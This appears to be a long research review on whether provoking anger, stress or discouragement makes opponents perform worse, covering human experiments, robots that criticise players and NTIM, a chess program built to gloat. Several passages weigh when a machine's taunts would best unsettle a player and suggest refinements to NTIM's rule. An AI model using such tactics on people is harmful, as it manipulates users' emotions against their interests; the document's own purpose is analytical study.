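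The 171 students in the first experiment wrote for ten minutes, some about events that had made them angry and the others about their day and how they usually spend their evenings. They then played ten rounds in groups that included both angry students and others. In the first round, the angry students missed the best reply by an average of 27.5, compared with 22.3 for the others. Over the next nine rounds, anger added about 1.9 to a player's error, after adjustment for how the game had gone so far. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* (Castagnetti and Proto, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives average winnings of £2.96 a round for the angry students and £3.72 for the rest.

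Castagnetti and colleagues also estimated how many steps of reasoning students used for each guess. About 34% of the angry students' guesses looked random, compared with 25% of the other students'. Only 9% of the angry students' guesses fitted two steps of reasoning, compared with 18% in the other group.

The prize was fixed, so whatever the angry players lost went to their opponents. An equal share was £3.33 a round. A calm player with two angry opponents averaged £4.19, while calm players in groups with one angry player averaged £3.45. This is good evidence that anger can impair performance and that an opponent can profit from it. However, the players had not provoked one another, so the experiment did not test whether an opponent could cause the anger.

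### Why sadness did less harm

Another 180 students went through the same procedure, except that the emotional writing was about sad events. Sadness had no significant effect on how far their guesses fell from the best reply. If anything, sad students made fewer guesses that looked random (22%, compared with 30% in their control group).

The researchers do not claim to know why anger and sadness had different effects. They suggest that anger may make people think quickly and instinctively, lose interest in the game, or think less well in general. They also cite earlier work in which angry people relied more on stereotypes and less on the strength of an argument. Sadness is a low-arousal state, so it may not push people towards the first answer that occurs to them. But Castagnetti and Proto found that neither emotion significantly changed how long players took to guess, which averaged 7.5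 seconds. If anger had made people hasty or bored, they would probably have answered faster.

The contrast between anger and sadness is also weaker for money than for accuracy. Anger reduced winnings by an estimated 66p a round and sadness by 53p. Only the estimate for anger is statistically significant, but both are so imprecise that they give no real reason to think anger reduced winnings more than sadness did. Even for accuracy, the difference between the two effects falls just short of significance in a rough comparison.

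### When the provoker needs the target's cooperation

*The Influence of Anger on Strategic Cooperative Interactions* (Castagnetti, Massaro and Proto, 2021) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can do well, unlike the guessing game, where one player's loss is another's gain. In each round, players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 48 units if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 50 and the other 12. There is a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 units now but risks losing 23 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating.

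The researchers showed some of their 62 participants a five-minute film clip of older pupils beating up a boy, and the rest a documentary about Alaska. People who had watched the beating cooperated about 18% less and earned an average of £10.80, compared with £16.62 for the others. Most of the earnings gap seems to come from slow play. The angry group earned only about 4 units less per round, or roughly a tenth, but anger made them take longer to decide, so they got through fewer games in the time available. This differs from the duelling result, where anger made people shoot sooner.

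A follow-up with 73 people online replaced the human partners with computer programs. Anger made no significant difference against programs that always cooperated or always defected. Others responded to what the person did. One copied the person's previous move, and another cooperated until the person defected, then always defected. Against the responsive programs, angry participants cooperated 55% of the time and calm ones 60%, although cooperating would have earned them more. Their anger came from the film rather than the programs, so the study shows only that anger can make someone play worse against a machine.

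Making a partner angry in this game is usually a bad idea, because each time the partner defects against a cooperator, the cooperator earns 12 instead of 48. The same can be true of bargaining, as Castagnetti and Proto show with a simple model. One player proposes how to split 100 units, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder loses her temper at any offer below 40 and then accepts at random, with a 39% chance of accepting 39, a 38% chance of accepting 38, and so on. If the proposer offers 40, he keeps 60 for certain. If he offers 39, he has only a 39% chance of keeping 61, so he averages about 24. Her temper makes her worse at bargaining once she is angry, but if he knows about it in advance, he offers her more.

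### Insults before a contest

Insults resemble what a chatbot could produce more closely than office work does. In *Trash-talking*, Yip, Schweitzer and Nurmohamed (2018) first asked 157 people to imagine sending an opponent either a boastful, insulting message or a neutral one before a letter-counting contest. People expected the insulting message to make the opponent less focused, but not more motivated.

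The researchers then ran an experiment with 178 students. Each student chatted online with another student for two minutes and learned that the two of them would compete for $1. The chat then resumed, with a member of the research team secretly writing the opponent's messages. Half the students read that they were "definitely going to lose" to someone smarter and faster, and the other half read that whoever did better would get the money. All the students then had two minutes to drag as many on-screen sliders as possible to specified numbers.

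The insulted students placed an average of 5.57 sliders correctly, compared with 4.15 for the others. This is a medium-sized effect (d is about 0.5) in the opposite direction from the one a provoker would want. The insulted students also saw their opponent as more of a rival (4.43 versus 2.98 on a seven-point scale). A statistical analysis suggested that rivalry explained part of the extra effort, but the students rated rivalry after the contest, so their effort might have influenced their ratings.

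A second experiment added groups that received small talk or no message, to test whether the neutral message had made people relax. The insulted students still did better. In other experiments, Yip and colleagues found that targets would give up money to see the insulter lose and were more likely to cheat. An insult reduced effort when the two people had to cooperate. It also made people worse at a creative task, even in a competition.

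The results for sliders and creativity fit the distraction account of choking. An insult gives people a reason to try harder but also distracts them. People have enough attention to drag sliders while dwelling on the insult, but they may not have enough to come up with an original idea.

The cheating result suggests that a provoker can also benefit by getting the target to break the rules. Materazzi could gain from provoking Zidane without making him play worse, because Zidane was sent off for the headbutt. A target who breaks the rules can lose a match while trying as hard as ever, and a study that measured only skill or effort would miss this.

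The people in Yip's first study seem to have been worse judges of provocation than the men in Gneezy and Imas's study, but they were only imagining a contest and had no money at stake. The men had also just squeezed the force meter themselves, which may have made it easier to guess how anger would affect someone's grip.

### Rising opponents in tennis and chess

These experiments involved small prizes and strangers. The best evidence on professionals with a lot at stake concerns a milder kind of intimidation. Medical Xpress' *Science shows hype about your opponent actually messes with your game* (2019) reports a study by Hemant Kakkar and colleagues of more than 117,000 professional tennis matches and over 5 million observations from amateur online chess. Players did worse against an opponent who had been climbing the rankings than against an equally matched opponent who had not.

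An alternative explanation is that a player who is improving quickly may already be better than their ranking, which reflects past results. The researchers therefore looked at double faults, where a tennis player misses both attempts at a serve and loses the point before the opponent has touched the ball. Players made more of these against rising opponents. This makes nerves a more plausible explanation, but a player who expects a strong return may also deliberately risk a harder serve.

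In online experiments with more than 1,800 people, participants felt more threatened by a rising competitor than by an equally ranked one who was not rising. They felt less threatened if they first reminded themselves of their own strengths, or if they had a reason to doubt the ranking, such as a clerical error. The link between feelings and play remains an inference, because the experiments measured only feelings and the match records measured only play.

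A player could deliberately provoke an opponent by mentioning a winning streak, and a website's operator could do it by displaying one. Winning the matches would not count as provocation by itself. Mentioning or displaying a streak would take less effort than thinking up an insult, and might also be less likely to start a feud.

Good field evidence on anger is scarcer. *Analysis of the Different Scenarios of Coach's Anger* compared how youth basketball teams played in the three possessions before and the three after their coach got angry. When the coach had been mildly angry several times and the team was defending in a close game, the team scored more points in two of its next three attacks. But coaches tend to get angry when things are going badly, so some improvement was likely anyway. The person causing the emotion was also the players' own coach, not an opponent.

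### The wrong task or the wrong person

*Toward a Theory of Emotions in Competitive Sports* (Jekauc, Fritsch and Latinjak, 2021) discusses one theory in which anger brings an urge to lash out, which helps in sports that need aggression and large movements and does harm in those that need precision. The force-meter result fits this theory well, but the slider result does not, because stopping a slider at exactly 751 takes a steady hand and the insulted students were better at it. How much a task depends on effort may matter more than the size of the movement.

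| Emotion and cause | Task | Effect on the target | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at an opponent who assigns unpaid work | Squeezing a force meter | Helps | Moderate: one experiment, 140 men |
| Anger at an opponent who assigns unpaid work | Choosing when to shoot in a duel | Harms | Moderate: one experiment, 120 men, with a small gain for the opponent |
| Anger from a memory | Guessing 70% of the average | Harms | Fairly good: preregistered experiment with 171 students, but no opponent caused the anger |
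| Sadness from a memory | Guessing 70% of the average | No clear effect | Weak: 180 students, and winnings may have fallen |
| Anger from a film | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Harms, and can also cost the partner | Moderate: two small studies |
| Rivalry after an insult | Dragging sliders for a prize | Helps | Fairly good: two experiments |
| Reaction to an insult | Creative task in a competition | Harms | Limited: one experiment |
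| Threat from a rising opponent | Professional tennis and amateur chess | Harms | Mixed: huge samples, but no random assignment |

People react differently to the same provocation, so choosing the right task would not be enough. In the slider experiment, the insulted students' scores varied almost twice as much as the others' (a standard deviation of 3.49, compared with 1.85), which suggests that the insult spurred some students on far more than others. *Anger Weakens Behavioral Inhibition Selectively in Contact Athletes* reports that anger-related words made it harder for athletes in contact sports to hold back a response, but had no significant effect on non-athletes. Yet a direct comparison of the two groups found no difference, so the study is only weak evidence that contact athletes are easier to provoke.

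The extra strength in the force-meter contest was gone after ten minutes. The guessing game's ten rounds of 7.5 seconds each took little more than a minute of thinking, so the students may have finished before their anger had time to fade. In a long match, a provoker might have to keep insulting the target, and each new insult could make the target try harder.

The sums from Gneezy and Imas's contests give a rough idea of how often a provoker would have to be right. Suppose he cannot tell whether he is in a contest like the duel, where full provocation gains him 28 cents, or one like the test of strength, where it costs him $1.45. To break even, he would have to be in a contest like the duel about 84% of the time. The figure would differ in other games, and a program that makes thousands of attempts could learn from its mistakes. But if Nora had been playing her chess game half-heartedly,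 a reminder of Tuesday's blunder might have made her start concentrating.

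## Whether robots and game programs can unsettle a human player

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov won the first of six games against IBM's computer Deep Blue and resigned the second, then learned that he could have drawn it. According to the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion*, he never recovered his composure, played defensively for the rest of the match, and lost the last game after a simple mistake. Nobody seems to have designed Deep Blue to unsettle him. Unlike an intimidating chess program called NTIM, it had no way to take its opponent's feelings into account.

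The story is less clearly about emotion than it first appears. According to HackerNoon, Kasparov told his adviser Frederic Friedel that the computer had played so well that he hadn't considered the drawing line. So he gave up half a point because he overestimated the machine, before he knew he had missed a draw and could be upset about it. He lost the match by one point, so a draw in that game would have tied it if the other results had stayed the same.

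IBM's team recognized that the news might unsettle Kasparov. HackerNoon quotes Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, who said he was glad not to have the problem himself and that Kasparov would need "great nerves" not to let it bother him. Campbell was commenting on a piece of luck, so his remark isn't evidence that IBM planned to unsettle Kasparov. Kasparov also hinted that a person had intervened in the game, comparing it to Maradona's "hand of God" goal. IBM denied this, The Conversation reports. If Kasparov believed that people were cheating him, some of his distress was about them rather than the machine.

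The Conversation also credits Deep Blue with a psychological advantage, because it kept threatening to open a line of attack and forced Kasparov to defend on every move. But the programmers had added this technique after learning from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin that it was good chess, so it would have been worth adding even if it couldn't unsettle an opponent.

Kasparov mainly blamed exhaustion. He had prepared for a different style of play, and after the second game he felt he had to watch for every possibility. By the sixth he had no energy left to fight. In 2016 he said that reviewing the games had raised his respect for the Deep Blue team and lowered his opinion of his own play, according to Rare Historical Photos. Distress, tiredness, suspicion and poor preparation could each explain the result, and one player in one match cannot show how much each mattered.

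### A robot that criticises its opponent

In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), Roth, Reig and colleagues deliberately tried to influence players. At Carnegie Mellon University, 40 people with an average age of 27 each sat across a table from Pepper, a humanoid robot that can talk, gesture and make eye contact. They played 35 rounds of a game called Guards and Treasures on a tablet while Pepper made occasional remarks. Half the players heard encouraging remarks, such as "I have to say you are a great player." The other half heard discouraging versions, with words such as "terrible" in place of "great".

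Pepper's remarks came from a simple language program that the researchers had trained on film scripts and given a dictionary rating how pleasant or unpleasant words are. The program finished the script before the game began, so the remarks did not depend on how well the person was playing or how they felt. The experiment therefore tested whether a machine's remarks can change people's mood and play (steps 3 to 5 of the chain), but not whether a machine can tell when to make them.

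In each round, the player chooses one of eight gates. Every gate shows a reward, a penalty and the probability that a guard is behind it. A player who picks an unguarded gate gets the reward, and one who picks a guarded gate pays the penalty. The expected value of a gate is

U = R(1 − g) − Yg

where R is the reward, Y the penalty and g the probability of a guard. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard is worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points on average. The best strategy is to work this out for all eight gates and pick the highest. Few people do that exactly, and it puts a good deal of strain on working memory.

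The researchers measured how closely people came to this ideal with a standard model of imperfect choice, called quantal response. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

probability of choosing gate i = exp(λUᵢ) / [exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + … + exp(λU₈)]

Here exp is the exponential function, and λ is the rationality parameter. If λ is 0, every gate is equally likely to be chosen. As λ rises, the choices concentrate on the best gate. The researchers found the value of λ that made a group's choices across all its rounds most probable.

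λ was 0.58 for the encouraged players and 0.51 for the discouraged players. If there were only two gates, one worth 2 points more than the other, the model would pick the better gate about 76% of the time with the encouraged players' λ and about 73% of the time with the discouraged players' λ. Over 35 rounds, a discouraged player would make roughly one extra wrong choice and lose 2 points by it.

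The difference matters more when there are more wrong choices. If eight gates are each worth one point less than the one before, the encouraged players would choose the best gate 45% of the time and the discouraged players 40%, so the discouraged players would score 6 or 7 points less over the game. Both groups did worse than people who played the game online in an earlier study, whose λ was 0.77. In the two-gate example, those people would choose correctly about 82% of the time.

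After the game, the discouraged players reported a less pleasant mood than the encouraged ones (p = .037). The two groups did not differ in arousal or in how much in control they felt, so the remarks seem to have left the discouraged players a little glum rather than furious or frightened. One discouraged player said that the robot "kept making me doubt myself".

### Did the criticism make people play worse?

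According to the university's press release, published by SciTechDaily as *Trash Talk Hurts Performance, Even When It Comes From a Robot* (2019), people performed worse when the robot discouraged them and better when it encouraged them. The experiment cannot show both effects, because every player heard either criticism or praise, and no comparison group played the 35 rounds against a silent robot. The difference could come entirely from praise helping people. Both kinds of talk could also have been distracting, with criticism slightly more so.

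The gap in λ between the two groups may not be real. Roth and colleagues report no significance test for it. Each group's figure comes from 700 choices, but only 20 people made them, so a couple of erratic players could have pulled a group's λ down.

The researchers did test who won. Of the discouraged players, 16 out of 20 finished with more points than the robot, compared with 15 out of 20 encouraged players. This is weak evidence that the rudeness did no harm, because with groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect a drop in wins only if discouraged players won about half as often as encouraged players, or less. Still, the robot won one game fewer when it was rude, so it gained nothing and step 6 of the chain failed. The press release also says that the criticised players "didn't score as well", which is hard to reconcile with the number of wins.

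Some of the players, seemingly about ten judging by the paper's statistical tests, came back for another 35 rounds in which Pepper switched from praise to criticism or the other way round. In their first session, those who heard criticism were more rational than those who heard praise (0.39 compared with 0.23). This gap is about twice as large as the one in the main result and in the opposite direction. It suggests that chance differences between small groups can easily produce a gap as large as the main one.

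λ then rose by an average of 21% among returning players who went from criticism to praise, and by 28% among those who went from praise to criticism. If criticism makes people less rational, the second group should have improved less. Roth and colleagues suggest that the earlier praise may have kept encouraging them. That is possible, but practice explains the improvement in both groups without any lasting effect of praise.

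Even if the difference was real, it could have come about without anxiety or anger. Players received a fixed payment, so they lost no money by trying less hard, and the discouraged ones liked the activity less. Some may have stopped doing the sums. Others may have believed the robot. Players learned which gates had guards only after the last round, so for 35 rounds Pepper's remarks were the only sign of how well they were doing. A person with a good method who hears that her play has become confused might sensibly try another one. Her play would then have suffered because of the false information rather than her mood.

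Distraction is another possible explanation. In interviews, 12 of the 40 players said that the robot was trying to distract them. Four of them had been hearing compliments, and one of those four compared it to doing homework while a friend kept talking. The other eight had been hearing discouraging remarks, so the content of the remarks may have mattered as well as the noise. Wondering about the robot's motives also leaves a player with less attention for the eight gates, even if she doesn't mind being called terrible.

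### A rude robot that helped

A year earlier, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola and colleagues had published an experiment in *Science Robotics* with nearly the opposite result. According to Futurism, they gave 58 young adults the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and ignore the word's meaning. This is difficult when the word "green" appears in red. Everyone did the test alone, then repeated it in one of three conditions. Some were alone again, and the others were with a small humanoid robot they had just met.

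The robot, called Meccanoid, first had a short conversation with each participant, in which it was either pleasant or unpleasant. When asked, for example, what it would want a new friend to know, the pleasant version said it already liked the participant a lot and the unpleasant version said it was bored, according to a report carried by MacSurfer. The robot then watched the participant for more than half of the second test.

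Inverse's *Early Evidence Suggests Robots Would Make Mean, Effective Teachers* reports that the people with the unpleasant robot improved significantly, while the other two groups stayed much the same. Spatola's explanation is that people found the rude robot threatening and unpredictable, so they watched it and became more alert. Each group had about 19 people, so the finding needs repeating. But unlike Roth and colleagues, Spatola's team included a group with no robot, so it is at least clear that the rude robot helped rather than that the friendly one did harm.

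The distraction account can reconcile the two experiments. Pepper talked while people compared eight gates. Meccanoid had finished talking before its test began, and people then responded to one word at a time, with almost nothing to hold in mind. If distraction explains the results, Pepper's remarks should interfere with comparing the gates far more than Meccanoid's silent stare interferes with the colour test. A program that insulted Nora just before a game of fast reactions might therefore make her more alert, while the same insult in the middle of a long calculation could make her lose track.

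However, a robot's gaze does not always help Stroop performance. Koelsch et al. (2021), in *Impact of social presence of humanoid robots*, gave the test to 91 people using a robot called Nina, which was neither rude nor especially friendly. For one group, Nina first showed that it could judge Stroop answers, with comments such as "That was a quick answer!" For another, it explained that it could judge a different test but not this one. A third group worked alone.

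People took an average of 743 milliseconds to respond when they were alone, 748 with the robot that could not judge them, and 773 with the robot that could, about 4% longer than alone. They were slower with that robot on every kind of item, including rows of plus signs, which contain no misleading word, so being judged seems to have taken up some general attention rather than made the words harder to ignore. The statistics probably overstate how certain these results are, because the analysis appears to treat each person's average times for four kinds of item as if they came from separate people.

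Nina's two versions looked the same, moved the same way and made the same motor noise, differing only in what people thought the robot could tell about them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of that belief better than the Pepper or Meccanoid experiments do, though Koelsch et al. did not measure whether anyone felt anxious. Thirty milliseconds would make no difference in a chess game, but it might occasionally decide who fires first in a shooting game between two evenly matched players.

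### Harsh feedback from a computer

Thuillard, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback*, wanted feedback more hurtful than Nina's mild judgements or Pepper's vague ones. They began their second experiment by giving 89 students in Switzerland a nearly impossible word puzzle. For most of the 15 items, fewer than one person in ten had found the answer in an earlier trial. After a five-minute wait, an experimenter handed some students an assessment in an opaque folder. In it, they read that their score was extremely low and that they seemed to have had great difficulty with a rather simple task.

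The researchers wrote the assessment and gave the same text to two groups. One group received a handwritten copy and believed that the experimenter's supervisor had written it. The other watched a program that appeared to analyse their answers, received a printout, and believed that new deep-learning software had produced it. A third group had a break instead.

Criticism supposedly from the software made students angrier than the break did (p = .002) and put them in a worse mood. They also reported more stress, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .052). Neither anger nor stress differed significantly between students who attributed the criticism to the software and those who attributed it to the supervisor. This is probably the best evidence that criticism from a machine can provoke anger, because the comparison group heard no criticism and the wording was the same for both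 supposed sources.

But the anger did not impair the students' performance. They then took a five-minute concentration test, worked on word puzzles, and listed possible uses for a brick. On all five measures of performance, the students who had received the software's verdict scored slightly higher than those who had taken a break. Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The exception was the number of uses for a brick, where the students who had received the verdict scored 6.0 and those who had taken a break scored 4.2 (p = .047).

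With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or even medium-sized impairment. But if the criticism did much harm, it would be surprising for every average to differ in the opposite direction. The brick result also conflicts with Yip and colleagues' finding that an insult made people less creative. One difference is that Yip's participants were competing with the person who had insulted them, while the students in Switzerland weren't competing with anyone.

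Thuillard and colleagues think that the students protected their performance by making an effort, and that this effort has a drawback that would not show up in a single test. They suggest that people might not keep up the effort if the criticism were repeated. The students received the feedback only once, before the tasks, whereas a chatbot can repeat its criticism every thirty seconds.

Both groups of students read the same sentences, but those who blamed the software felt less fairly treated than the supervisor's students did. Yet the software group found the feedback less distracting. Perhaps it is easier to dismiss an insult from a machine that shouldn't be judging people. One of Pepper's opponents said something similar, that they disliked some of the remarks but could not blame a robot for its programming.

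### Heart rate and stress hormones

People may say that a machine doesn't bother them even when their bodies react to it. Researchers usually test this with a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, the standard test in which people speak and do arithmetic in front of a panel. *Virtually stressed* (Zimmer et al., 2019) explains that the test combines being judged with having little control, and that it reliably raises heart rate and cortisol, a stress hormone.

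The test still causes stress when computer-generated figures replace the panel. *Evoking stress reactivity in virtual reality*, a meta-analysis, found that cortisol rose by 0.56 standard deviations from the start of such tests to its peak, and heart rate by 0.68. Pfeifer, Zoellner and colleagues (2024), in *Prior exposure to a sensorimotor game in virtual reality*, note that these effects are smaller than those with a live panel. The meta-analysis compares people with themselves before the test, so its figures include any stress from giving a speech and doing sums, regardless of who is watching.

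In *Use of a non-human robot audience to induce stress reactivity*, Turner-Cobb, Asif and colleagues replaced the human audience with robots. Participants spoke for five minutes about why they deserved their ideal job, then counted down from 1,022 in steps of 13. Three robots appeared to watch over a video call, fidgeting, staring or looking at the floor. The researchers had created all three by filming one small robot three times, moving it like a puppet to copy human actors.

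Among the 19 people in the analysis, cortisol rose significantly from just before the test to its peak afterwards. Heart rate also rose, but the increase did not meet the stricter significance threshold used to account for multiple comparisons. The study had no control group that did the same tasks without the robots, and a researcher sat in the room throughout. Nine participants said the tasks were stressful but the robots were not, six said nothing was stressful, and four said the robots added to the stress.

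A 2016 experiment by Kothgassner and colleagues, which Turner-Cobb and colleagues describe, included the missing no-audience condition. People spoke to a live audience, to a virtual audience, or in an empty lecture theatre. Both audiences raised heart activity, cortisol and reported anxiety more than the empty room did, and by similar amounts. An artificial audience can therefore cause stress beyond that of the task itself. But all these tests mainly measure stress, and they use arithmetic to produce it. Turner-Cobb and colleagues do not report how accurately anyone subtracted, so their study provides evidence on step 4 but not on step 5.

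### Language models

A modern chatbot could criticise people far more fluently than Pepper, and could refer to the mistake they had just made. Recent experiments on language models and stress have mostly used the models to support people instead. Yusuf, Money and Daylamani-Zad (2026) built an examiner designed to be supportive and compared it with face-to-face assessment among 35 students. Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, randomly assigned 297 people to talk to a person, talk to a chatbot or be in a control group, and measured heart-rate variability. Neither study used a deliberately hostile chatbot. It would be fairly simple to run an experiment in which a language model insults people while they work and someone scores the work.

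The closest recent experiment, reported in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026), gave 163 healthy people a worrying diagnosis in a simulated consultation. Some spoke to a human doctor, in person or by video. Others believed they were dealing with an AI doctor, either a text chatbot or an animated figure, but a person secretly controlled both.

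People reported less stress with the supposed AI than with a human doctor, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The average ratings were 52.1 and 63.5, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Cortisol fell over the session, and its overall level did not differ significantly between the four versions. People remembered the least of what they had been told when it came from the chatbot. If remembering a diagnosis counts as performance, the group that performed worst was among the less stressed, so distress does not explain the result well. It seems more likely that people remembered less because they were reading text, with no face or voice to hold their attention.

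| Study | What the machine did | Feelings or stress | Performance | Group without the machine or its criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Criticised or praised players during a game | Less pleasant mood after criticism than after praise | λ slightly lower, but no fewer wins | No |
| Spatola and colleagues | Was rude beforehand, then watched | Seen as threatening | Better | Yes |
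| Koelsch et al. | Watched, and seemed able to judge answers | Not measured | About 4% slower | Yes |
| Thuillard and colleagues | Supposedly wrote a harsh assessment | More anger and worse mood | No worse | Yes |
| Turner-Cobb and colleagues | Appeared on screen as an interview panel | Cortisol rose | Not reported | No |
| Mayer and colleagues | Supposedly gave a worrying diagnosis | Less stress than with a human doctor | Poorest memory with the chatbot | No, only human doctors |

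Researchers secretly stood in for most of the machines in these experiments. They wrote the software's verdict, operated the robot panel by hand or typed the chatbot's lines. This is a reasonable way to study how people react when they think a machine is judging them, but it doesn't show how well a real system would choose its words.

An AI's insults may also hurt less because people expect little malice from AI. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found in three of six studies (3,341 participants in all) that people were less afraid of being judged when they received support from an AI than from a person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has no feelings and so no social motive for judging anyone. The AI in these studies was kind, and the findings relied on self-reports, so applying them to a hostile chatbot is a guess. The researchers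 also warn that people's expectations may change as they get used to AI.

Credibility might change them, because people in Mayer's experiment reported more stress the more credible they found the consultation. Few of Pepper's opponents had reason to think the robot was a good judge of their play, since most of them were beating it. But if Nora's chess program has won their last forty games and tells her that her attack is hopeless, she has good reason to believe it, and she may resign a game she could have drawn.

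## Reading a player's emotions and choosing when to provoke

The robot Pepper followed a fixed script. A program that chose when to provoke people should be better at it, but this second step of the chain requires either an estimate of the person's emotional state or a rule of thumb that stands in for one.

### A chess program built to gloat

In *Using Negative Emotions to Impair Game Play*, the Leiden computer scientists DeGroot and Broekens describe NTIM (short for "intimidation"), a chess program meant to upset its opponents so that they play worse. They chose chess partly because of Kasparov's distress against Deep Blue, and they wanted to find out whether a program could cause such distress on purpose. They believed the idea was new; other researchers were giving software emotions to make it more believable or more pleasant to use.

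NTIM uses an off-the-shelf chess engine, which DeGroot and Broekens altered as little as possible. As the engine searches for a move, it calculates information such as who is ahead and by how much. A component called the decision support system passes this information to the rest of the program.

The next component appraises the position by judging whether each feature of the game is good or bad for the program. It records this as changes in valence (which the paper calls "pleasure"), arousal and dominance, each on a scale from −1 to +1. Weights then make some events count more than others, and a designer can change them to give the program a different personality, such as one that reacts strongly to losing pieces and hardly at all to an exposed king.

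The program keeps its current emotional state as three numbers, and the emotional-state manager updates them after each appraisal. It also stores a temperament, a set of states the program tends towards, which damps sudden swings. If nothing noteworthy happens for a while, all three numbers drift back to zero.

The behaviour management system then decides whether to make a noise and which one to make. It uses the program's emotional state, a set of assumptions about how intimidation works, and a record of the program's recent actions. It can also fake a reaction, so a program in a "worried" state could still give a bored sigh.

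The noises are recordings of comments, sighs and tapping fingers, grouped under headings such as contempt, impatience and disbelief. NTIM has no face or body, which DeGroot and Broekens saw as a stricter test because the program had to intimidate players with sound alone.

### One update of the program's state

DeGroot and Broekens describe the update in words, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose NTIM is playing Nora and has just won her rook, but its own king is slightly exposed. NTIM's designer has given material a weight of 1.5 and king safety a weight of 0.5, and its temperament halves every change.

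| Step | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the move | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Winning a rook | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| The same, × 1.5 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| Exposed king | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| The same, × 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Average of the two weighted changes | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| After temperament halves it | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.175 |
| New state | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.175 |

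The paper lists the positions of twelve emotional states on these scales, and the closest to the new state is "elated", at (0.50, 0.42, 0.23). "Angry" is much farther away, at (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25). The program might now play a contemptuous remark. If the next three moves were uneventful and the state shrank by a fifth each time, it would fall to about (0.15, 0.15, 0.09), and the program would be less likely to play such a remark.

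NTIM models its own emotions and guesses Nora's from the board, so none of these numbers measures how she feels. They would be the same if she were furious or if her brother were playing for her. NTIM assumes that a losing player feels bad, which is probably true more often than not, but some people lose cheerfully to a stronger opponent, and others are terrified of throwing away a winning position.

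### Why gloat instead of complaining?

DeGroot and Broekens considered having the program rant when it was losing or gloat when it was winning. They decided against ranting because a person who is ahead might enjoy it and play better. A person who is behind probably feels bad already, so gloating should make the feeling worse. They present this as an assumption and add "or so we hope".

They also wanted NTIM to limit how often it gloated. A player who hears contempt after every move may get used to it and recover. Several recordings of each kind of noise help for the same reason, since the same sigh is unlikely to keep bothering a player who hears it repeatedly.

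The argument about mood is reasonable, but a program that follows it will gloat when it has least to gain, because the opponent is probably already losing. Gloating might still produce the faster or more spectacular win that DeGroot and Broekens hoped for in such cases. A program designed to win more games should instead gloat mainly when the position is even.

A worse mood may not mean worse chess, either. In Castagnetti and colleagues' guessing game, anger made people's guesses worse, but sadness had no clear effect. If losing the rook has left Nora dejected, gloating might deepen her dejection without changing her play much. It might also make her angry, which could harm her play or, as with Yip and colleagues' insulted students, make her try harder. NTIM's rule treats every negative feeling as useful, so it doesn't distinguish between these reactions.

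The rule also leaves out players who are ahead but nervous. Suppose Nora is winning and the program mentions that she has lost three games this month from winning positions. DeGroot and Broekens's objection to complaining does not apply, because the remark gives her nothing to enjoy. On the distraction account, the remark could harm her play more than gloating would, because it gives her something to worry about while she has a lead to lose.

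### What became of NTIM

According to Broekens's web page, *Joost Broekens*, the paper appeared at a Belgian-Dutch AI conference in Nijmegen in 2003. DeGroot and Broekens were still developing the prototype and had no results yet, so they made its assumptions about intimidation adjustable. The paper is good evidence that people have deliberately designed a program to impair its opponent through emotion, but not that the program worked.

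There is little sign that anyone tested the program later. The section on emotion in games in Broekens's publication list, last updated in October 2021, includes the NTIM paper but no experiment with the program, though another group could have run one.

*Scalable and Flexible Appraisal Models for Virtual Agents* (Broekens and DeGroot, 2004) describes a successor to this machinery. It gave simulated emotions to the character in Pac-Man, whom the player steers through a maze while ghosts give chase. Three numbers represented the character's emotional state, which changed by (−0.5, +0.5, −0.5) when it saw a ghost and by (−1, +1, −1) when a ghost ate it. One person played a level while the program recorded the character's state. The researchers wanted to know whether they could make the character's emotions more detailed without making them inconsistent, and did not consider the player's own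 emotions.

A recent chess program also simulates emotions, but these impair its own play. *Ailed* (Resendez Prado, 2026) represents the program's emotional state as a single number from −100 (stressed) to +100 (overconfident), which the program calculates from the board. Under stress, its score against a program that imitates human players fell from 50.8% to 30.1%. This drop was by design, since the code makes weaker moves more likely when the number is low. Resendez Prado notes that the model has not been validated against data from human players.

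The formula is still useful here because it spells out the sort of guess that NTIM makes only roughly. Suppose someone applied it to Nora after she lost her rook. A rook is worth 5 points and material has a weight of 10, so if nothing else on the board had changed, the total would be −50. The formula turns this into a target using the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

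target = 100 × tanh(−50/50) ≈ −76

In the middle of a game, the state moves 18% of the remaining distance to the target after each move. Nora's would be −14 after one move and −34 after three. One part of the program would lower the chance of choosing the better of two moves from 80% to about 76% at −34 and to 67% at −100.

In this model, Nora's stress builds up over several moves, so a provoker might wait before saying anything. But in the invented game, she flushed at once and lost her queen within ten seconds. With another setting, the formula would put her worst moment right after the blunder. The best moment for a taunt depends on which setting is closer to the truth, and only data from people could show that.

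### Opponents that estimate the player's state

Game researchers call a system an "affective loop" if it causes an emotion, picks up signs of it, works out what the person is feeling, and adjusts what it does next. NTIM can't pick up those signs or work out what the player is feeling. Other games can, usually because their designers want people to enjoy themselves. Croissant, Schofield and McCall note in *Theories, methodologies, and effects of affect-adaptive games* that such games promise to improve players' performance as well as their experience, which is the opposite of what a provoker wants.

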